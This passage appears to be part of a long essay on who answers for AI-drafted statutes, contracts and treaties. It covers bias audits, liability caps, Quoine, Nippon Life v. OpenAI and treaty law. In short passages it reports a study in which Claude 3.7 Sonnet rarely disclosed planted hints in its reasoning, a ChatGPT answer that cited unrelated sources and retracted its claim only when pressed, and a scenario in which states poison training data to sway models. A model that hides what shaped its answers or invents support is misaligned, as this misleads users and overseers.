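Even with full access, an audit of the tool can't prove that a tilt caused a particular clause. Using the invented figures again, suppose the first sponsor's bill passed with the burden on tenants. If the model without the tilt would have matched the second sponsor's rate of 40%, about 20 of the first sponsor's 34 drafts with the clause would have contained it anyway. The chance that the tilt made the difference in the enacted bill is then about 14 in 34, or 41%. That is a strong reason for the legislature to reopen the question, but it would not be enough in a lawsuit where the tenant had to show that the tilt was more likely than not the cause.

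An auditor may also be testing a different model from the one that wrote the draft, because the vendor may replace or adjust the model between the vote and the audit. If the vendor offers a fixed version, an office can avoid this by testing that version at the start of a session and using it throughout.

### Who should have to look

The vendor can test for bias most thoroughly, since it has the model's internals, the earlier versions and the money. But it also has an interest in the result, especially when the bill is about AI, and it doesn't know what a legislature wants from a housing law. The adopter knows that, or can decide it, and is the only one who can change the text. The adopter should therefore have to make sure that somebody has checked a binding text, and the vendor should have to keep the tested version of the model available and let an independent auditor examine it.

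A small city couldn't meet this duty alone. Marking 100 drafts at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and a city manager like Lee Spell doesn't have that long for each ordinance. But thousands of cities use the same few models for the same kinds of ordinance. A state drafting office or an association such as the NCSL could test each model once on zoning, water fees and tenancy, and publish the choices the model tends to make when nobody specifies them. A manager would then need only a one-page list of those choices. The shared tests would miss bias from the city's own documents or prompts, but the city can examine those itself.

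It is harder to decide who should see the detailed results, because a published list of loopholes would help people exploit them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released five of their 36 schemes, gave all 36 to researchers at the US tax authority, and offer the rest to others who want to fight tax avoidance and sign an agreement. A legislature could restrict loophole reports in the same way until it has fixed the text. Results on ordinary defaults carry no such risk, and the people affected have a good claim to see them. Confidential prompts could go to an auditor who is sworn to secrecy and reports only the findings. Disclosure rules would need to settle whether anyone must keep the prompts.

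Consumer contracts are the least protected against hidden bias, because the company that adopts the text benefits from the bias and has no reason to look for it. A consumer protection agency would have to look instead. It would have one advantage over an auditor of statutes, because standard terms are public and there are thousands of them. Without seeing any prompts, the agency could compare the terms companies adopted before and after they began drafting with AI, and check whether disclaimers grew broader and remedies weaker. It couldn't tell from the terms alone whether the models or the companies had caused the change, but customers who had lost a remedy would have reason to want it restored in either case.

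## Who bears the loss when an AI-drafted contract goes wrong

The wording of a signed contract normally determines which party bears a loss. A customer who has lost a remedy to a slanted clause therefore starts from a weak position, because the customer agreed to it. *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), an article on AI in contracting, finds "no readily apparent answer" to who should be accountable when an AI-drafted contract does harm, but this is too pessimistic as between the two parties who signed. The harder question is whether the party that bears the loss can recover it from a lawyer or a software company.

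### Why a signature binds

A court decides whether two people have made a contract by asking what their words and conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable person. Lawyers call this the objective test of agreement. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000, and later swore he had been joking. The court held him to the sale. Hoffman points out in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that this test has a subjective limit, because the buyer had to believe the offer was serious.

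A signature also binds the signer to terms they haven't read. In 1934 an English court ruled against a café owner who had bought a cigarette machine that didn't work. The order form excluded the seller's liability in small print that she had never read, but she was bound by it because she had signed the form. American courts call this the duty to read.

*Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026) applies these rules to AI drafts. The objective test is "indifferent to the technical provenance of the text", so parties who adopt a generated document without much review bear the risk. Mik also argues that language models can't reason or apply law to a particular deal. That claim is badly out of date, but her account of contract law doesn't depend on it, because a signature binds the parties however good or bad the draft is.

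### A liability cap that neither side noticed

In an invented example, a brewery hires a contractor to install and maintain a cooling system. The owners settle the price and the dates and never discuss what happens if the beer spoils. The brewery's lawyer asks an LLM for a contract, and the draft contains this sentence:

> The Contractor's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the event giving rise to the claim.

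The lawyer and the contractor both overlook it, and both owners sign. The brewery pays $60,000 in December. The contractor installs the system badly in January, and from February the brewery pays $2,000 a month for maintenance. In June the system fails and $500,000 worth of beer spoils.

Without the sentence, the contractor would owe damages for the foreseeable loss, which probably includes the beer. The sentence, which nobody asked for, caps those damages at $60,000 and so has cost the brewery at least $440,000.

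The brewery's best hope may be rectification (Americans say reformation), in which a court corrects a document so that it records what the parties agreed. But the brewery has to prove that earlier agreement, and the owners never talked about liability. American courts generally excuse a careless failure to read when the document departs from an earlier deal, but not when nobody negotiated the point. Mik adds that courts won't use rectification to write a new contract, so they may be reluctant to correct a draft that needs many changes.

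In the 2019 English case *FSHC v GLAS*, a company had to supply a missing piece of security for a loan. The documents it signed did that, but they also imposed onerous extra obligations. The Court of Appeal upheld rectification because the evidence showed that both sides had meant the documents only to supply the missing security. The brewery would need similar evidence of a shared intention, such as an email in which the contractor promised to pay for any beer it ruined. The lawyer's prompt might show what the brewery wanted, but it wouldn't be enough because the contractor never saw it.

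A court can also set a contract aside for mistake, but the mistake usually has to concern something basic, such as whether the goods still exist. Not knowing about a clause doesn't count. The brewery would have a better case if the contractor had spotted the cap, realised that the brewery hadn't, and kept quiet.

Judges can repair garbled wording by interpretation when it is clear what the words should have been, and they can strike out an unlawful clause. The cap is lawful and clearly worded, so neither remedy applies. Mik thinks clauses like this may cause the most trouble, because courts don't release people from bad bargains. As models improve, they will write less nonsense, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes will probably be ones that courts enforce.

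Unfair-terms law mostly protects consumers. Under EU law, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate doesn't bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. Companies might try to use AI to avoid this rule. *Pure Imagination*, by Lingwall and Hyde, discusses "mass-bespoke" contracts, in which a model would write a different contract for each customer. A company could then claim that its terms were no longer standard. That argument should fail if the customer still had no say in the terms.

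The law gives a brewery less help. American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, though many states make an exception for gross negligence. English law lets a business limit its liability for negligence only if the limit is reasonable, so a careless contractor might lose the cap in England. The contractor would reply that the brewery's own lawyer supplied the cap.

### Reading the clause against its drafter

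The cap is also ambiguous, because "the event giving rise to the claim" could be either the bad installation in January or the breakdown in June. The brewery had paid $60,000 in the three months before the installation and $6,000 in the three months before the breakdown.

Under an old rule called contra proferentem, courts read an ambiguous term against the party responsible for it. Sprintlaw's *Contra Proferentem Rule* explains that British courts first interpret the clause in the ordinary way and turn to the rule only if two plausible meanings remain.

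A party can be held responsible for contract language it didn't write. In Missouri, ambiguous language can count against a party that adopted and submitted it, according to vLex's *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016). Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term* (2016) gives a similar principle for international business. The brewery supplied the cap, so under both versions it would recover only $6,000. But British courts often apply the rule against whoever relies on the clause, especially to limit liability. Here that is the contractor, so the brewery would get $60,000. The British version seems fairer in this case because the contractor gains from the unclear words.

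An article in Precision Farming Dealer raises the question of whether an AI-drafted contract has a drafter, unless the person who wrote the prompt counts as one. A court that follows Missouri's test can avoid this question by asking who presented the draft, which is usually clear from the parties' emails.

It is harder to determine who drafted a clause when both sides use the same model. The contractor's lawyer might run the brewery's draft through that model and return it with the cap reworded. Sharing a model doesn't make the vendor a party to the contract or the wording neutral. A court could attribute the final words to the contractor, or it could treat the contract as joint work and not apply the rule. Joint work seems the better description if both sides had a real chance to change the clause. Many commercial contracts also contain a sentence that excludes the rule, and a model trained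 on them may add that sentence even if neither side requests it.

### When two agents make the deal

Some companies may leave negotiation to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly every US state has adopted a 1999 model statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, thinks the law has no good reason to enforce agreements made by language models when they reflect no human intention. Toomey sees the objective test as a way of finding evidence of what people meant, so it has no purpose where nobody meant anything. Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, finds that ordinary contract law can handle such deals, including outputs that nobody expected. Zhai's view seems more practical for most purchases. Someone who uses an AI agent to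 buy steel wants the seller to rely on it, and shouldn't be free to back out of the deal if the price falls. Toomey's objection is stronger for a strange term that neither company would have expected.

Hoffman separates the question of whether a company is bound from the question of what it is bound to, and thinks AI agents make the second much harder. When the words of a deal are ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood at the time. If that fails, they use tie-breakers such as contra proferentem, which reads the words against the party that drafted them, or declare that there was no contract. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, two merchants agreed on cotton arriving by the ship *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and the buyer didn't have to take the cotton. Hoffman worries that such rare misunderstandings could become common when two agents close a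 deal overnight with no shared history to explain their words.

*Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore, is the leading case on whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2's software posted offers on it. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when market data ran short. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data. The exchange's software then bought ether for two customers at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

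Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Programs don't know anything in the relevant sense, so the court looked at what the programmer knew. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer. Four of the five judges found no such knowledge and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

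Hoffman calls this a relatively easy case because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Anyone could check the programmer's decision in the code. By contrast, the engineers who built a language model have never heard of the brewery, and the user may have typed only "buy at reasonable terms". A court that asked what the user actually knew would nearly always find that they knew nothing, and this test would give companies a reason not to look. It would be better to ask what the user should have known, for example from a message in which the agent flagged a price as a likely mistake.

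The agent's records cover only part of this. Hoffman distinguishes a record of what the agent was told, what it was authorised to do and what it committed to from a trustworthy account of why it did so. Such records increasingly exist, but a trustworthy account of the agent's reasons may not. In 2025 research, Anthropic planted hints that changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, and the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

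Hoffman offers a sample clause that would stop either side from using agents' prompts, logs or reasoning to interpret the contract. Either side could still use these records to prove fraud or show that an agent exceeded its authority. Excluding the reasoning is sensible, but excluding the prompts and logs is more doubtful, since they are more reliable than the reasoning and may be the only evidence of which agent proposed an ambiguous term.

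### What the lawyer and the firm owe

Once its claim against the contractor has failed, the brewery will turn to its own lawyer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers don't have to be experts in the technology, but they must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they can't let it replace their professional judgment. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract in a large set.

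That flexibility wouldn't help the brewery's lawyer, because a single contract that a client is about to sign isn't a large set. A cap on the other side's liability is also one of the first things a commercial lawyer looks for. In Opinion 705, issued in February 2025, the Texas bar's ethics committee likewise told lawyers to verify what AI produces.

Opinion 512 also requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained. The supervising lawyer has to answer for the draft even if a paralegal typed the prompt. In experiments on legal review, people with AI help still missed defects, which gives firms a reason to take these duties seriously.

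Breaking an ethics rule can lead to discipline but doesn't by itself entitle the client to damages. To get damages, the brewery has to prove malpractice by showing that the lawyer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Carelessness looks easy to prove, and it hardly depends on the use of AI, because a lawyer who copied the same cap from an old template would be just as careless.

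Causation is harder to prove, because nobody knows whether the contractor would have signed anyway or insisted on some limit if the lawyer had deleted the cap. Suppose the brewery's shortfall is $440,000 and there was a 60% chance that the contractor would have signed with no cap. In England, since *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* in 1995, a client can recover for the lost chance, which here is 0.6 × $440,000, or $264,000. California requires proof that the better deal was more likely than not, so the brewery would recover the full $440,000. If the chance were 40%, it would recover $176,000 in England and nothing in California.

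The law firm normally has to pay for its lawyers' negligence at work, and its insurer usually pays most of the bill. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a firm can't make a client give up malpractice claims in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer to advise on that agreement, but the firm's software vendor faces no such restriction.

### What the vendor's terms leave

In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice and to check its output for accuracy. It limited its liability to the larger of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For a lawyer who had paid $20 a month for a year, the limit was $240. This cap is similar to the one that harmed the brewery. Vendors revise these terms often, and the version in force when the lawyer used the tool is the one that applies.

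Larger firms can negotiate their terms with AI companies. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* describes lawyers drafting contracts with these companies that include warranties (promises about the product) and indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses). The risks it lists include copyright, trade secrets, privacy, fairness and cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims. Such an indemnity helps if a publisher sues over the model's output, but not if a client sues over a bad clause. If the firm bought its tool from a company that rents the model from someone else, two sets of terms can limit what the firm recovers.

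The brewery never accepted the vendor's terms, so it could try suing the vendor directly. But its loss is purely financial, and courts rarely make a company pay for that kind of loss when it has no contract with the person who suffered it. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damaged property. Krell's California statute bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but the brewery would still need legal grounds to sue.

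A decent argument for making vendors pay more is that a vendor can find out that its model keeps adding caps and fix that for everybody, while each customer sees only one contract. But the vendor knows nothing about the brewery's deal, and the lawyer could have caught the cap in a minute. If a lawyer was paid to read the draft, it seems the lawyer should bear the loss.

Some people use AI to draft contracts without hiring a lawyer. Nenadic's *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* notes that templates have long made this possible without AI, and that the newer tools produce more personalised contracts. A mistake in a printed template appears in every copy, so someone eventually notices it, whereas a model may make a different mistake in each customer's contract. If a company advertises its product as able to draft contracts for people with no lawyer, a $100 limit on its liability is much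 harder to justify.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A pending American lawsuit tests whether an AI company can be liable for legal work done with its chatbot, in this case court filings rather than a contract. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and promised not to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed in Chicago in March, she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and it concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied. She then used it to write dozens of filings in a second lawsuit.

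Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, aiding her abuse of the court process, and practising law without a licence. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the arguments on 9 October.

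OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's claims require. It also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool for people without lawyers. These positions are compatible, because a book of legal forms can be useful without having intentions, although Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too". Nippon Life's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its tool.

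The insurer still has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement. It argues in its complaint that ChatGPT was "aware" of the agreement because Dela Torre described it in the chat, and also alleges that OpenAI monitors how people use ChatGPT. A judge following *Quoine*, which doesn't bind an Illinois court, would ask what the people at OpenAI knew or should have known about Dela Torre. That is probably very little, unless the monitoring drew someone's attention to her chats.

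The settlement was an ordinary contract that ChatGPT didn't help write, and the company suing is the user's opponent. So the case won't determine whether a brewery can recover from a vendor for a bad clause. The licensing claim could still matter to contracts, because Illinois courts have defined the practice of law to include preparing "legal instruments of all kinds". If the judge rules that ChatGPT practises law when it writes motions, the next plaintiff will argue that it also does so when it writes leases. Nippon Life also points to a change on 29 October 2025, when, it says, OpenAI's terms began to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. OpenAI said at the time that the rule wasn't new.

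### Few reported disputes so far

No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 is known to depend on an AI-drafted clause. The article in Precision Farming Dealer also found no court ruling on a contract drafted solely by AI.

The nearest case, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided in Delaware in March 2026, is about using a chatbot to get out of a contract. Krafton, a games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and promised its sellers up to $250 million more if the studio did well. The judge found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" in removing the studio's key employees, according to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026). Using the chatbot did not excuse Krafton, and the advice became evidence against it. The judge reinstated the chief executive, extended the period for earning the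 extra payment and left damages for later.

The shortage of cases doesn't show that AI drafts contracts well. Contracts can run for years before anyone reads the liability clause, and many disputes end in a private settlement or arbitration. AI's role is also hard to see in the cases that do reach court. Under the objective test, a brewery suing its contractor gains nothing by revealing that a chatbot wrote the liability cap, and its lawyer has good reason not to mention it.

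## Treaty text drafted with AI

A lawsuit over a contract can reveal that a chatbot helped draft it, but few treaty disputes reach a court, and diplomats do much of their drafting in private. Nobody has publicly identified a treaty in force with a clause written by a language model. The evidence so far consists of preparatory work, experiments and one accusation.

### What is documented and what is only alleged

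Most recorded uses of AI do not produce binding text. For a master's thesis, *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, Foloppe (2025) interviewed three experts and diplomats from six small missions to the United Nations in Geneva. The diplomats used chatbots to summarise documents, draft speeches and look for allies. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Ai Negotation Tools and Technologies* (2024) describes a session at a UN conference on desertification, where a trainer showed young negotiators how to upload a draft decision to Google's NotebookLM and get help with drafting recommendations.

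Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, writes that diplomats already use AI to draft bilateral agreements. Slunkin names no agreement but, as a former diplomat, may well know of some. The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* describes software that drafts a peace agreement between Ukraine and Russia from a user's preferences on territory, security, justice and the economy. Its makers gave it 374 past peace agreements and ceasefires, and data from 45 experts who had played a negotiating game. The software's output is a simulation, and neither government is known to have used it.

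In April 2026, the United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and three different ten-point peace proposals were in circulation. US vice president JD Vance told reporters that the first was "probably written by ChatGPT" and went straight into the garbage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance attempts to clear up confusion around three Iran war peace proposals*. He gave no evidence. Even if he was right, Washington rejected the proposal, so it created no obligations for anyone.

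Vance also attributed the plan to "a random yahoo in Iran", though the White House press secretary said that the Iranians had put it forward. Legally, this charge is more serious than the claim that AI wrote the plan, because a government can adopt a chatbot's text as its own position, but a text from someone with no authority to speak for the government isn't its proposal. Calling a document AI-written may be another way of claiming that nobody responsible has endorsed it.

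### Two draft treaties by ChatGPT

In 2025 two American law professors, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, reported the fullest public test of an AI model as a treaty drafter. They first asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft a treaty that would keep AI out of nuclear command and control and that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle, apparently without making it legally binding.

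ChatGPT's draft defined AI, nuclear command and control, and automated decision-making. It banned using AI to automate a launch decision and, in a separate provision, integrating AI into any part of the command infrastructure. States could still use AI for administration and logistics, and for "advisory, predictive, or analytical support" to human decision-makers within certain limits. They could also use it in early-warning systems kept separate from command and control. The draft provided for verification through a UN mechanism, annual transparency reports and inspections by independent experts.

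Deeks and Hollis found that ChatGPT's draft was coherent and included almost everything they would have expected. ChatGPT wrote it in 15 seconds, while they would have needed at least several days. Copilot's draft was similar but somewhat less detailed and realistic. ChatGPT also gave them eight arguments for persuading China to join, such as the risk of cyberattacks on AI in nuclear systems. When they asked how the United States could convince China that it wouldn't cheat, ChatGPT made some suggestions they wouldn't have thought of.

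The weakest part of the draft is probably the line between the support it allows and the integration it bans. For example, a model might estimate from radar data that there is an 80% chance of an incoming missile. Giving a general that estimate is analytical support, but in a crisis it could settle the launch decision. A few days later, Deeks and Hollis gave ChatGPT its own draft again. ChatGPT proposed defining "direct human control" more clearly and distinguishing more clearly between defence systems and nuclear command functions. They thought both were good ideas, and a negotiator who had stopped at the 15-second draft would have missed them.

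In their other experiment, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT to draft an extradition treaty between the United States and China. The United States has 116 such treaties, but none with China. Most of ChatGPT's terms were standard, but two grounds for refusing a request were not. One allowed refusal because of the death penalty. American negotiators sometimes accept this exception but don't usually seek it, because the United States also executes people. Deeks and Hollis thought it made sense here because China is secretive about its executions and can impose the death penalty for non-violent crimes.

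The other unusual reason for refusal barred extradition if a state had substantial grounds for believing that the request's real purpose was persecution. Deeks and Hollis suggested that ChatGPT may have drawn on the UN's model extradition treaty, which has a similar clause, or on the many texts in which Americans accuse China of prosecuting dissidents and religious minorities under the pretext of ordinary crimes. When they asked ChatGPT about the clause, it referred to political persecution in China and to American asylum obligations. An explanation that a model gives afterwards is weak evidence of a clause's origin, and the wording may be a better clue.

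| Text | Grounds of persecution listed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's draft | Race, religion, nationality, gender, political opinion |
| US–Ireland treaty (1983) | Race, religion, nationality, political opinion |
| UN model treaty | Race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin, political opinions, sex, status |

The Irish treaty has no term like "gender", while the UN model includes "sex". This points slightly towards the UN model, although an AI trained on recent legal writing might add "gender" anyway.

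Both additions address American worries about China, though China could also use them, for instance to refuse to hand over a suspect who could be executed in Texas. Deeks and Hollis had asked for a treaty between the two countries, yet ChatGPT's explanation for the persecution clause cited American concerns. A Chinese diplomat who made the same request might therefore start from a draft that favours the United States. Repeating the request in Chinese and with a Chinese model would be one way to test this.

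These results are also old. Deeks and Hollis used a version of ChatGPT from July 2024 and rated such models no higher than a junior associate or a student research assistant. Models have improved enormously since then. Deeks and Hollis also graded the drafts themselves, knowing that a machine had written them, and did not compare them with drafts by people.

### How a state could influence other states' drafts

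Deeks and Hollis think language models will play four roles in international law. Three of these are the collaborator, which saves a lawyer time on a summary or first draft; the creator, which produces useful ideas the lawyer would have missed; and the confounder, which misleads the lawyer. In a related test, ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea 200 nautical miles wide. Asked for evidence, it gave sources about Australia's own 12-mile limit, and it withdrew the claim only when pressed.

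They worry most about the role of corruptor. Some international law is customary, meaning it depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. If enough officials accept a model's account of a rule without checking it, their belief could change the rule. States would then have a reason to flood the internet with material that supports their preferred view, so that future models learn it.

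The same method could influence treaty drafts. A state that wants a certain fishing clause to become standard could put it in dozens of published model agreements and wait for other countries' chatbots to suggest it. Deeks and Hollis have no data showing that anyone has done this. Slunkin cites a related finding from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites 33% of the time. A slanted fishing clause would be harder to detect than a false news story, because reasonable people disagree about what a fair clause looks like. Training a model only on official UN documents wouldn't solve the problem, since states write many of those documents.

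### When a treaty clause binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on treaties. United Nations records list 119 parties. The United States isn't one of them, but much of the Convention restates customary law that also binds non-parties, as the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state consents to a treaty through a person with authority to represent it, and it makes no difference who wrote the text. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have this authority because of their office, while others generally need a document called full powers (Article 7). An act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it (Article 8). An AI agent that accepted a treaty by email would therefore not bind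 a state on its own, whereas a company's software can bind the company to a contract. A state can consent by signature, ratification or any other agreed means (Article 11). Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26).

A state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty (Article 27). Suppose a country's constitution required people to draft its treaties, much as Krell's amendment would require human decisions in California's lawmaking. Under Article 46, breaking that rule would invalidate the country's consent to a treaty only if the breach was obvious to other states and the rule was fundamentally important and concerned the country's competence to conclude treaties. Other states can't tell from a clause whether a person wrote it, so a claim that the consent was invalid would nearly always fail.

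Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can challenge its consent to a treaty if it was mistaken about a fact or situation that formed an essential basis for agreeing. It can't do so if it contributed to the mistake or had warning of it. For example, a state might accept a border because its chatbot described a mountain range that doesn't exist. Article 48 covers that kind of mistake, but the state's failure to look at a map would almost certainly count against it. An error only in the wording leaves the treaty valid, and the states can correct it under Article 79.

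Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, fraud means deceit by another negotiating state. If an AI company secretly trained its model to favour mining firms, a state that signed the resulting text could rely on this article only if another negotiating state was behind the scheme. In that case, the deceived state could reject the whole treaty or, in some cases, only the affected clauses (Article 44). It would lose that right if it went along with the treaty after learning the facts (Article 45).

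### A river clause in two languages

In an invented example, two states share a river and run a joint commission to manage it. The commission's secretariat asks a language model for a pollution clause in English and French:

> Each Party shall control discharges from factories in its territory.
>
> Chaque Partie contrôle les rejets des usines situées sur son territoire.

In English, controlling discharges means keeping them within limits. The French *contrôler* can mean that, but it often means to check or inspect. Both sentences read well on their own, and nobody compares them closely. The states sign and ratify the treaty, which makes both language versions authentic. The upstream state then inspects its factories every month and records what they release, but doesn't limit it. Pollution kills €3 million worth of fish at a farm downstream.

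Both states consented, so the clause binds them. The downstream state can't claim error, because its mistake was about wording and it had both versions in front of it. It can't claim fraud either, since the upstream state deceived nobody.

Article 79 covers mismatches between languages, and a corrected text normally replaces the old one from the beginning. But the article applies only if the states agree that there is an error. If the treaty has a depositary (the state or organisation that keeps the original), the depositary proposes the correction and sets a deadline for objections. The upstream state will object, because limiting discharges costs money. Errors in treaties are fairly common, and this procedure suits those that benefit nobody.

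Interpretation is the states' only remaining option. Under Article 33, the two versions have equal authority and a tribunal must presume that they mean the same thing. It first applies Article 31, reading the words by their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the versions still differ in meaning after that and any use of the drafting history, the tribunal chooses the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

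The downstream state has the better argument. *Contrôler* can mean "limit", but "control" would rarely mean "inspect" in an English sentence about pollution, so limiting discharges fits both versions. A preamble about reducing pollution would make the downstream state's case very strong. If the rest of the treaty is only about sharing data on the river, the upstream state has a decent reply.

The tribunal can also consult the preparatory works under Article 32, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is ambiguous or absurd. Suppose the secretariat's February draft used "limit" and *limiter*, and its April draft used "control" and *contrôler*. The upstream state may have negotiated a weaker duty in March, or the model may have changed the words while editing. If the secretariat's log for April contains only the instruction "make this more concise", and no delegation asked for a change,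 it is much more likely that the model changed them.

The Convention doesn't define preparatory works, so the states could argue about whether the log counts. A state would have a good argument that it does if the secretariat sent it to both delegations with the draft. The argument would be weak for a private chat between one delegate and a chatbot, for much the same reason that a staffer's prompt is poor evidence of what a legislature meant.

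AI may be more useful for finding mismatches between language versions than for writing the clause. The UN has six official languages, which make 15 pairs, so fully checking a 40-article treaty means comparing 600 pairs of articles. A small foreign ministry can't spare people for that, but a model could do it overnight and flag a word such as *contrôler* for a lawyer to review.

### Who answers for the river clause

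The downstream state's claim is against the upstream state, which can't defend itself by blaming the secretariat or its software. If the tribunal finds a breach, the separate law of state responsibility determines what the upstream state must pay. If it finds no breach, the loss remains in the downstream state, where the owner of the fish probably bears it.

The delegates answer to their own governments. A minister can discipline a diplomat who failed to compare the two versions, but this doesn't help the other state. Even a diplomat who ignores instructions usually binds their own state. Under Article 47, breaching a specific limit on a representative's authority can invalidate the state's consent only if the other negotiating states knew of the limit beforehand.

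The secretariat is harder to hold to account. It isn't a party to the treaty, and international organisations generally have immunity from national courts. But its member states control its budget and can demand an explanation, and its records may be the only evidence of how the wrong word got into the text. It should therefore have to keep the log and tell both delegations that it used a model.

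This duty matters even more in large negotiations, where the chair's draft can be every government's starting point. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a constantly updated "rolling text" in 2024, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. There is no evidence that AI wrote any of it. If a chair used a model to draft such a text, more than a hundred governments could be negotiating from that model's default choices.

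The Vienna Convention doesn't apply to the model's vendor. The vendor has obligations only under its contract with the secretariat, which probably limits its liability to a small sum. As with the brewery's contract, the loss should fall on a party that could have read the text, though this is harsh on a state that could send only two people to the talks.

### What small delegations gain and what they depend on

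Foloppe counts a mission in Geneva as small if it has five or fewer diplomats. The six small missions in the thesis were those of Andorra, Barbados, the Central African Republic, Latvia, Malta and Nauru. Their diplomats miss meetings because several take place at once, and they cover too many subjects to become expert in any. They also can't always get help from home because of the time difference. Officials in Barbados can't step in during morning talks in Geneva, and officials in Nauru can't during afternoon talks.

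All nine interviewees thought that AI helps small delegations get better results. The diplomat from Nauru used it to identify a resolution's likely supporters and the arguments for and against the resolution, and later co-signed it. But seven of the nine expected AI to leave the imbalance of power unchanged or make it worse, because large delegations can use the same tools with more money and staff. These are the opinions of only nine people, and no one measured the results of a negotiation.

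Small states could gain a lot even if the gap with larger states stays the same. A delegation that notices a harmful clause before signing protects itself, even if its rivals have better software. AI may also help small missions most with reading, since large missions already had lawyers to read everything.

On the last day of the September 2026 session of the autonomous weapons talks, American and Russian diplomats removed safeguards from the draft, NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports, citing The Washington Post. One of these safeguards required people to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), another account of the Post's report, adds that this happened in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations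 to follow.

People made these edits, as far as anyone has reported. A model could have compared the old and new versions in a minute and listed what had been removed. But a diplomat who used ChatGPT for this would have given a confidential text to an American company while negotiating with the United States. Most of the diplomats in Foloppe's thesis used commercial tools from American companies and had no control over what happened to their data. The diplomat from the Central African Republic sometimes shared sensitive information with ChatGPT to save time. Jérôme Duberry, whom Foloppe quotes, compares using a foreign or private model in negotiations to "bringing an unchecked stakeholder into the room".

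A model's country of origin doesn't reveal its geopolitical preferences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. The United States had voted no on 2,104 of these, while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had voted yes.

| Model | Developer's country | Yes votes on all 5,555 | Yes votes on the 2,104 opposed by the US |
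|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 37.8% | 36.1% |

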